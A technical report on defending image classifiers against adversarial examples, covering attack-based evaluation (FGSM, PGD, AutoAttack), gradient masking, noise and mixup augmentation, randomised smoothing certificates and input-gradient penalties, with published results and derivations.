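# Data augmentation and regularisation as defences against adversarial examples in image classifiers

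## Adversarial examples and how defences against them are measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "panda" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that alterations too small for a person to see could change a network's prediction, and that images altered to mislead one network often misled others, even those trained on different data.

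Of the many defences against adversarial examples, some filter images before they reach a trained network, while others change how the network learns. Data augmentation and regularisation are both in the second group. Augmentation alters the training images, while regularisation adds a penalty to the loss that training minimises. Judging either one takes a careful test, and many published tests in this field have turned out to be too weak, so this report covers measurement before the defences themselves.

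### One image and a limit on the change

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a classifier from Google, labelled the original photograph correctly. Goodfellow and his colleagues then raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, which is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can store. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

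The size limit is part of the definition, because without one an attacker could simply paste in a picture of a gibbon. Researchers call the set of changes that an attacker may make the threat model. The most common one in image classification is the l-infinity ball, which limits the largest change to any single pixel value. If $x$ is an image with $d$ pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the attacker may choose any image in

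$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)=\{x'\in[0,1]^d:\ \max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon\}.$$

The number ε (epsilon) is the radius of the ball. Image files record each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 means that a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. All the values may change at once and independently. Some papers give the same radius as 0.031 or 8.

A radius can also be too large for a meaningful test. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label. The choice of norm also matters, because training against l-infinity changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of change. Some experiments instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change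 (the l2 norm).

Most of the experiments use four collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 of them kept for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes with 500 training images each. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, also with 500 training images each, at 64 by 64 pixels. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the network's input is commonly 224 by 224 pixels. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), a large re-test of published defences, used l-infinity radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and these are the values to expect unless a source gives another. Older papers often add MNIST,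 a set of small grey-scale handwritten digits, usually with a much larger ε of 0.3.

### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

Attackers usually find adversarial examples using the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which training reduces. The loss is high when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a low probability to the true label $y$ of image $x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, shows how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

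The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses that gradient once:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, gives the simplest example of how such small changes add up. Moving each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, or ε times the number of pixel values times the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the score shifts by about 96 times the average weight size, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to behave the same way. Their attack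 supports this, as it raised one convolutional network's error rate to 87.15% on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.1 on preprocessed images.

For a linear classifier of two classes FGSM finds the worst image in the ball. For a neural network it generally does not, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that its inventors built it for speed rather than for optimal results. Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends more computation on the same problem:

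$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker starts from a random point $x^0$ inside the ball, takes a sign step of size α, which is smaller than ε, and then applies the projection $\Pi$. For the l-infinity ball, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the range 0 to 1. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats the process. PGD-10 means ten such steps. With random restarts, the attacker runs the whole procedure from several starting points and succeeds if any run does.

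PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM because a network's loss surface is curved. The gradient at the original image describes the surface well only near that image, but FGSM uses it for the entire distance ε. PGD recomputes the gradient after every short step, and restarts help when one run ends at a poor local maximum. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The corresponding MNIST network's accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under a hundred steps of PGD with twenty restarts.

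Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find images with much higher loss. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks, but it has not justified testing defences in general with PGD alone, for reasons related to the gradient itself.

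### Augmentation and regularisation as objectives

Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over $N$ training images. Data augmentation keeps the average and changes the images. Regularisation keeps the images and adds a term:

$$\text{augmentation:}\quad \min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(\theta,T(x_i),y_i\big)$$

$$\text{regularisation:}\quad \min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,R(\theta,x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

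Here $T$ is an alteration of the image, often chosen at random each time the image is used. Flipping a photograph left to right is the simplest case. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods including Cutout, which blanks out a random patch, and MixUp, which overlays two images and mixes their labels in the same proportion. In the other objective, $R$ measures a property the designer wants to keep small, and the constant λ sets how much it counts relative to the loss. A long-standing example is weight decay, where $R$ is the size of the weights. A penalty aimed at adversarial examples might instead measure how steeply the loss changes around each image.

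Adversarial training is augmentation in which $T$ turns each image into an adversarial example against the current weights, so the network minimises a worst-case loss. Augmentation usually imitates variation that the test images will probably contain, as flips and shifts do, but Goodfellow and colleagues observed that adversarial examples hardly ever occur naturally and instead expose faults in the classifier.

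The two objectives can also coincide. Take a linear classifier with labels $y=\pm1$ and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)})$. The worst change inside the ε ball lowers $y(w\cdot x+b)$ by exactly $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so training on worst-case images means minimising

$$\log\Big(1+e^{\,\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|\,-\,y(w\cdot x+b)}\Big).$$

Here, training on adversarially changed images is equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights. This penalty sits inside the loss and fades once the classifier is confidently right about an image, whereas ordinary weight decay continues to apply. No such exact formula is available for deep networks, but the similarity explains why a penalty can sometimes approximate adversarial training with less computation.

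### What a robust accuracy score means

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limits of the threat model. Defences often raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy, so a paper should report both.

Clean accuracy can be counted directly, but robust accuracy depends on a search for adversarial examples, which may miss some. If PGD finds no adversarial example near an image, one may still exist. Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how one working attack is enough to break a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack works.

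When a search for adversarial examples fails, the cause is usually gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to the attacker although adversarial examples still lie nearby. This can happen without the designer intending it. A classifier computes one raw score per class (a logit) and converts these into probabilities, and the standard cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes no decisions, because the highest logit stays highest. But it pushes the predicted class's probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and a strong version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced this only to 79.67%. A set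 of attacks that included some unaffected by logit scaling reduced it to 40.22%.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that suggest a defence is masking gradients. A single-step attack may beat an iterative one, or an attack that only queries the network for its outputs may beat one with full access to its weights. Random sampling within the ball may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Attack success may also fail to rise as ε grows, or fail to reach 100% when ε has no limit. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs do not cover every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still score well because of masked gradients.

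### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

A better safeguard is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values before classification, plain PGD fails because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The tester can keep the rounding on the forward pass but treat it as leaving the values unchanged on the backward pass, which is approximately true and gives a usable gradient. If the defence alters the image at random, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to examine nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on giving the attacker misleading gradients, and the adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

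After that, researchers began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen later defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. Hand-made attacks differ from paper to paper, so the resulting scores are hard to compare.

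AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled, is the common yardstick. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, checks its progress at set points, and halves the step and returns to the best image so far when too few recent steps have raised the loss.
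- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with another loss, and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- Targeted FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss inside the ball.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

The loss in targeted APGD-DLR deals with the scaling problem. Its untargeted form, the difference of logits ratio, is

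$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, and the constant cancels.

Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published classifiers without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. No single attack would have been enough for all the classifiers. One CIFAR-10 classifier by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR. On another classifier, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack lowered accuracy the most.

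*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust classifiers. Its scores are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence, and it does not adapt to unusual designs. A defence that does something AutoAttack's four attacks were not built to handle still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

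### Why every score needs its attack

An ordinary network with no defence shows how far apart the scores can lie. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, used as a baseline a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into square patches and relates the patches to one another. It had learned from a large version of ImageNet and then received further training on CIFAR-10. These are its accuracies:

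| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 97.88 |
| FGSM | 44.01 |
| PGD-10 | 52.04 |
| CW (an attack that uses a different loss) | 18.98 |
| BIM (repeated small FGSM steps) | 0.76 |
| PGD-20 | 0.27 |
| FAB | 0.01 |
| APGD | 0.00 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 |

This transformer has practically no robustness, but testing it with FGSM alone would give a robust accuracy of 44%. That is almost exactly the accuracy that the defended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps under AutoAttack at 8/255 (44.04%).

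The PGD-10 score looks wrong. Ten steps should not do less harm than one, and a fall from 52% to almost nothing between ten and twenty steps is implausible if all other settings stayed the same. Yagoda and colleagues state neither the radius nor the step size. Their own diffusion-based classifiers lose almost no accuracy under PGD-10, and four of the six score slightly higher than their clean accuracy, so the most likely explanation is a badly configured attack. PGD-10 results should therefore be reported with the step size, radius and number of restarts. The table also gives some of the diffusion-based classifiers higher scores under AutoAttack than under APGD. AutoAttack includes APGD and counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack, so this should not happen if both ran on the same images with the same settings, and those figures are not reliable evidence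 of robustness.

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores is smaller, though not negligible, among classifiers with real robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists seventeen ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench at ε = 4/255, with scores under both PGD-100 and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 images. Eleven of them scored between 42.3% and 56.1% under PGD-100, and each scored 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. Gaps of that size can erase one model's lead over another. One convolutional network led a small transformer by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD-100 but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The transformer's lead under AutoAttack is only seven images in a thousand and means little by itself.

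## Random noise, mixed images and randomised smoothing

Augmentation adds almost no computation to training when training doesn't include attacks. Whether the network then withstands an attack depends on how much less harm a random change does than a deliberate one of the same size. A short calculation gives this difference for a linear model.

### Random noise and the worst case

The linear classifier from the discussion of FGSM has d = 3,072 inputs. If every entry of its gradient is either g or −g, an attacker who can change each input by at most ε can shift the output by up to εdg.

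Now suppose that the changes are random instead, each drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. One such change has a standard deviation of ε/√3. The variances of independent changes add up, so the standard deviation of the output is εg√(d/3). The attacker's advantage is therefore

$$\frac{\epsilon d g}{\epsilon g\sqrt{d/3}}=\sqrt{3d}=\sqrt{9216}=96.$$

At ε = 8/255, noise typically moves the output by about g, and the attacker moves it by about 96g. If the output is 10g from the threshold at which the label changes, noise would have to move it by ten standard deviations to cross, which in practice never happens. The attacker needs to change each pixel value by only 0.83/255, less than one brightness step. A classifier can label millions of noisy copies of an image correctly and still have an adversarial example this close to it, so correct labels under noise are very weak evidence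 that a classifier can resist an attacker.

The same gap appears in real networks, which are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest change that alters a classifier's label with the distance needed to alter it in a random direction. They proved that the random distance is about √d times the shortest one, as long as the boundaries between classes curve only slightly. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 400 for ImageNet, and it compares Euclidean distances. The linear example has an additional factor of √3 because uniform noise changes most pixel values by well under the limit ε, while the attacker changes each one by the full ε.

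Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who picks the most harmful combination of m randomly chosen directions. The required change is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest adversarial change. They tested this on 1,000 images for each of four networks, two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, with m between d and d/100. The average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. At m = d/100, the attacker has lost 99% of the directions but needs a change only ten times longer, which may still be too small to see. Their table does not include pure noise (m = 1), where the theoretical bounds are also widest. Franceschi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later derived the same √d scaling for those two kinds of noise and found that their bounds accurately predicted the behaviour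 of deep networks.

Even networks trained to resist attack classify noisy images much more accurately than attacked ones. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) trained a 20-layer residual network on PGD examples from CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 76.67% of clean images, 71.24% of images in a test labelled "GN" (presumably Gaussian noise, though they do not give its size) and 43.12% of images attacked with PGD-20 at 8/255.

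### Training on noisy images

Gaussian noise augmentation adds a new, normally distributed random number to every pixel value each time an image is used in training. The standard deviation σ sets the noise level. Several researchers have suggested supplementing adversarial training with this method, or even replacing it. When σ is small, the augmentation works approximately like a penalty on the input gradient.

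The linear model shows how much noise such a defence would need. Gaussian noise moves the output by σg√d, in standard deviations. Suppose training succeeds in keeping 99% of noisy copies on the right side of the threshold, which puts the clean image 2.33 standard deviations away from it. An attacker's shift of εdg is then harmless if

$$\epsilon<\frac{2.33\,\sigma}{\sqrt d}.$$

Noise with σ = 0.05, on pixel values between 0 and 1, protects against changes of about half a brightness step (0.5/255). Protecting against changes of 8/255 requires σ of about 0.75, which hides most of the detail in a small photograph.

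Clean accuracy falls at much lower noise levels. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) measured a clean test error of 5.53% on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer residual network trained without noise. The error was the same when they trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on the network's input scale, but rose to 6.41% with σ = 0.1 and 7.16% with σ = 0.2. They tested noise only as a baseline for a different kind of augmentation.

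### Mixup and its first robustness results

Mixup blends pairs of training images together with their labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues write each label as a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. They then draw two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ at random and train on

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

With λ = 0.7, a cat image and a truck image blend into one that is 70% cat, and the network should give "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "truck" a probability of 0.3. The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Setting α = 1 makes all weights between 0 and 1 equally likely, while a small α keeps most blends close to one of the two originals. Mixing is meant to make predictions change linearly between training images rather than fluctuate. On clean images, it cut the same 18-layer network's test error from 5.6%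 to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100.

Since defences usually cost clean accuracy, one that improved it would be very attractive. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with 101-layer residual networks and a radius of 4 brightness steps. In one set of attacks they used the gradients of the network under attack. In the other they made the adversarial examples on a separate network with ordinary training and then showed them to the network under test. Converted from error rates, the accuracies are:

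| Attack | Ordinary training (%) | Mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, network's own gradients | 9.3 | 24.8 |
| Ten FGSM steps, network's own gradients | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| FGSM, examples from another network | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| Ten FGSM steps, examples from another network | 42.7 | 59.1 |

The paper's claim that mixup is 2.7 times more robust comes from the first row and doesn't hold in the second. After ten steps, the mixup network has 0.4% accuracy, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues acknowledge that neither network is robust to this attack. The true label is among the mixup network's five most probable answers for only 4.2% of images after ten steps, against 6.6% with ordinary training. AutoAttack starts with a stronger version of the same procedure, so it is unlikely to leave accuracy any higher. Mixup seems to make the gradient at the original image less useful to a single-step attacker without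 removing the adversarial examples nearby.

Mixup's gain is larger against adversarial examples made on another network, and it persists when the attack takes ten steps. This gain matters if the attacker has no access to the target network. But the comparison probably overstates mixup's benefit, because the ordinary network was trained the same way as the network used to make the examples, and adversarial examples are likely to transfer more easily between similar networks.

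### A theory of mixup

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, gave a mathematical account of the FGSM result. A mixed image equals $x_i+(1-\lambda)(x_j-x_i)$, which is the original image plus a push towards another one. They expanded the loss to second order in the size of the push and averaged over all pairs. What comes out is the ordinary loss plus three penalty terms, so mixup is approximately a form of regularisation. One of the terms depends on the slope of the network's output towards the average training image, and another on its curvature. The remaining term is the easiest to interpret. For two classes and the logistic loss, it equals

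$$\frac{\mathbb E[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\;\mathbb E_{r}\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(r-x_i)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $f$ is the network's output before conversion to a probability, $p_i$ is the resulting probability for image $i$, and $r$ is a randomly chosen training image. (The averages over λ use a slightly altered Beta distribution.) The term is large when the output changes steeply on the way from one training image to another.

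Zhang, Deng and colleagues then compared this approximate mixup loss with the loss under attack, also expanded to second order. For a linear classifier that labels every training image correctly, they proved that the mixup loss is at least as large as the adversarial loss. Training that lowers the first must therefore also keep the second low. The proof covers l-infinity changes of up to

$$\epsilon_i=c\;|\cos(\theta,x_i)|\;\mathbb E[1-\lambda]$$

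for image $i$, where $\cos(\theta,x_i)$ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the image, and every image has a root-mean-square pixel value of at least $c$. They extended the argument to networks with standard ReLU activations.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the protection. With α = 1, the average of 1 − λ is one third. If c is 0.5 and the weights point in a random direction relative to a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine would be around 1/√3072, or 0.018, and ε would be about 0.8/255. An ε of 8/255 would require a cosine of 0.19. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the smallest cosine over the training images tends to grow during training, so the real ε may be larger than 0.8/255.

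The theorem is also limited because it gives an upper bound on an approximation that is reliable only for small changes. The penalty shown above restrains the gradient along directions that lead from one training image to another, but an attacker can use other directions. A fine pattern of pixel changes that hardly appears in the differences between photographs would avoid most of the penalty. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim protection only against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and leave PGD to future work. This is consistent with the ImageNet experiment, where the advantage disappeared after ten steps.

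Mixup does little more when training includes an attack. Huang and colleagues added it to adversarial training with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, and did the same with Cutout and with CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with the same patch of another. They applied each method either to the clean images before the attack or to the finished adversarial examples. These are the accuracies at 8/255:

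| Augmentation added to PGD training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.91 | 42.13 | 40.64 |
| Mixup on clean images | 62.66 | 40.89 | 46.29 |
| Mixup on adversarial images | 73.98 | 39.87 | 40.31 |
| CutMix on clean images | 62.63 | 40.72 | 48.35 |
| CutMix on adversarial images | 72.15 | 40.61 | 44.14 |
| Cutout on clean images | 70.10 | 36.49 | 40.84 |
| Cutout on adversarial images | 69.72 | 27.61 | 28.46 |

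CutMix on clean images appears to improve robustness clearly under CW-20 but reduce it slightly under PGD-20. Only the lower of the two scores counts. By that measure, the unaugmented network scores 40.64%, and the mixup and CutMix networks all score between 39.87% and 40.89%. These differences are too small to be meaningful, because the unaugmented network's PGD-20 score varies from 42.13% to 43.12% across three of the paper's tables, under what appear to be the same settings. Mixing the clean images also lowered clean accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and Cutout was clearly harmful.

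### Randomised smoothing

Noise becomes far more useful if the classifier also adds it at test time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed this idea, which others had proposed shortly before with weaker guarantees. They train an ordinary network $f$, the base classifier, on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To label a new image, they make many noisy copies of it, run each copy through the base classifier and return the class with the most votes. In the limit of infinitely many copies, this gives the smoothed classifier

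$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The vote comes with a guarantee. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class to a noisy copy of $x$, and suppose that p is above one half. Then no change with a Euclidean (l2) length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, because 99% of normally distributed values lie less than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

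The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the evidence. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ with it. Many different base classifiers would give the winning class a share p of the original cloud. The one that loses the most votes after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the winning class's share falls to

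$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as the length of δ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes. The theorem therefore needs no assumptions about the network's design, size or training. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p alone, since the flat-boundary classifier does change its answer beyond R.

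Training on noise matters because a network trained only on clean images usually cannot recognise heavily noisy ones, so p would be low and the vote often wrong. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the same noise-trained network has no such protection when it classifies a single clean image in the usual way.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of ε in every pixel value has an l2 length of ε√d, so for a CIFAR-10 image this radius covers l-infinity changes up to 1.16/55.4 = 0.021, or about 5.4/255. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius covers only 0.8/255. Smoothing works because it uses noise far larger than the changes it has to resist. For the CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of σ√d, or about 28, which is 24 times R and again reflects the √d gap between random and worst-case changes.

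### How much smoothing can certify

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least r. Unlike accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack, it is a lower bound on robustness, apart from a small statistical risk, and no future attack within the radius can reduce it. For CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer residual network as the base classifier, Cohen and colleagues reported these percentages:

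| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

The column for r = 0 is clean accuracy. More noise extends the guarantee to larger radii but leaves fewer images recognisable, so clean accuracy falls from 83% to 47%. An l2 guarantee needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the whole l-infinity ball at ε = 8/255. The best classifier in the table certifies 14% of images at a radius of 1.5, so it would certify at most that share at ε = 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε, though without a guarantee. The smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy may be higher than its certified accuracy, because real networks are rarely as unfavourable as the flat-boundary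 case.

On ImageNet, with a 50-layer network and 500 test images, the best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at that time. A change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each, but a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the whole photograph alters each value by only a third of a step.

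### The cost of voting

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance per image that the resulting radius is too large. If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the procedure can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, which explains the sudden zeros in the table, such as those at r = 1.0 for σ = 0.25.

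Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting an ImageNet image's label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%.

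Attackers can also exploit abstention. A change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the classifier may then refuse to answer, even though the theorem rules out a wrong label. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet guarantee that a model is secure.

### Later work on certificates

One way to raise the certified radius was to combine adversarial training with Gaussian smoothing. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), this produced the largest certified l2 radii of the time.

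Another approach, diffusion-denoised smoothing, avoids the need to train the classifier on noisy images. The method, which *Beyond Classification* (2025) explains step by step, adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes most of it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures) and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The vote and the certificate work as before because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier in the theorem. The designer can therefore use a strong existing network. For example, the ImageNet classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) has a clean accuracy of 88.6% before noise is added.

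Denoised images still differ systematically from real photographs, and a classifier trained only on real photographs loses accuracy on denoised ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significantly better l2 certificates from training the classifier to handle this difference. Its ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters and its classifier 87 million, so most of the parameters used on each noisy copy are for removing noise. More denoising steps do not necessarily help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* found that they add randomness of their own, and that averaging over five votes to counter this raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

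Two methods from 2026 aim to reduce the computation needed for certification. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates its predictions once so that the radii hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster. It also reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0 for l1 changes, where the limit applies to the sum of all pixel changes. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%.

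These percentages cannot be compared directly with the l2 results of Cohen and colleagues. An l1 ball is much smaller than an l2 ball of the same radius, and an l1 budget of 3.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only a quarter of a brightness step. The new figures also depend on how closely the linear approximation matches the network, whereas the original theorem holds for any base classifier.

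## Penalties on the input gradient

Training on noisy or mixed images penalises the input gradient of the loss only indirectly. A designer can instead add a gradient penalty to the training objective. Against an l-infinity attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε, the suitable penalty is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient. For small ε, training with this penalty approximates adversarial training, because the worst-case loss is, to first order, the ordinary loss plus the penalty.

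### FGSM training as a penalty

Write $g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ for the gradient of the loss at image $x$. When an attacker adds a small change δ, the loss rises by about $g\cdot\delta$. This has the same form as the score of a linear classifier, with $g$ in place of the weights, so

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)-L(x)\;\approx\;\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1.$$

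The sum $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the l1 norm of the gradient, and the FGSM step is the change that reaches this maximum. If the attacker's limit is on Euclidean length instead, the same argument gives the l2 norm.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used this expansion to connect augmentation with regularisation. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on the average of the clean loss and the loss after FGSM. For small ε this is

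$$\tfrac12\big[L(x)+L(x+\epsilon\operatorname{sign}g)\big]\approx L(x)+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\lVert g\rVert_1.$$

FGSM training is equivalent to an l1 penalty on the input gradient, as long as ε is small enough for the first-order expansion of the loss to hold. Training on the attacked images alone, rather than on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, doubles the weight of the penalty.

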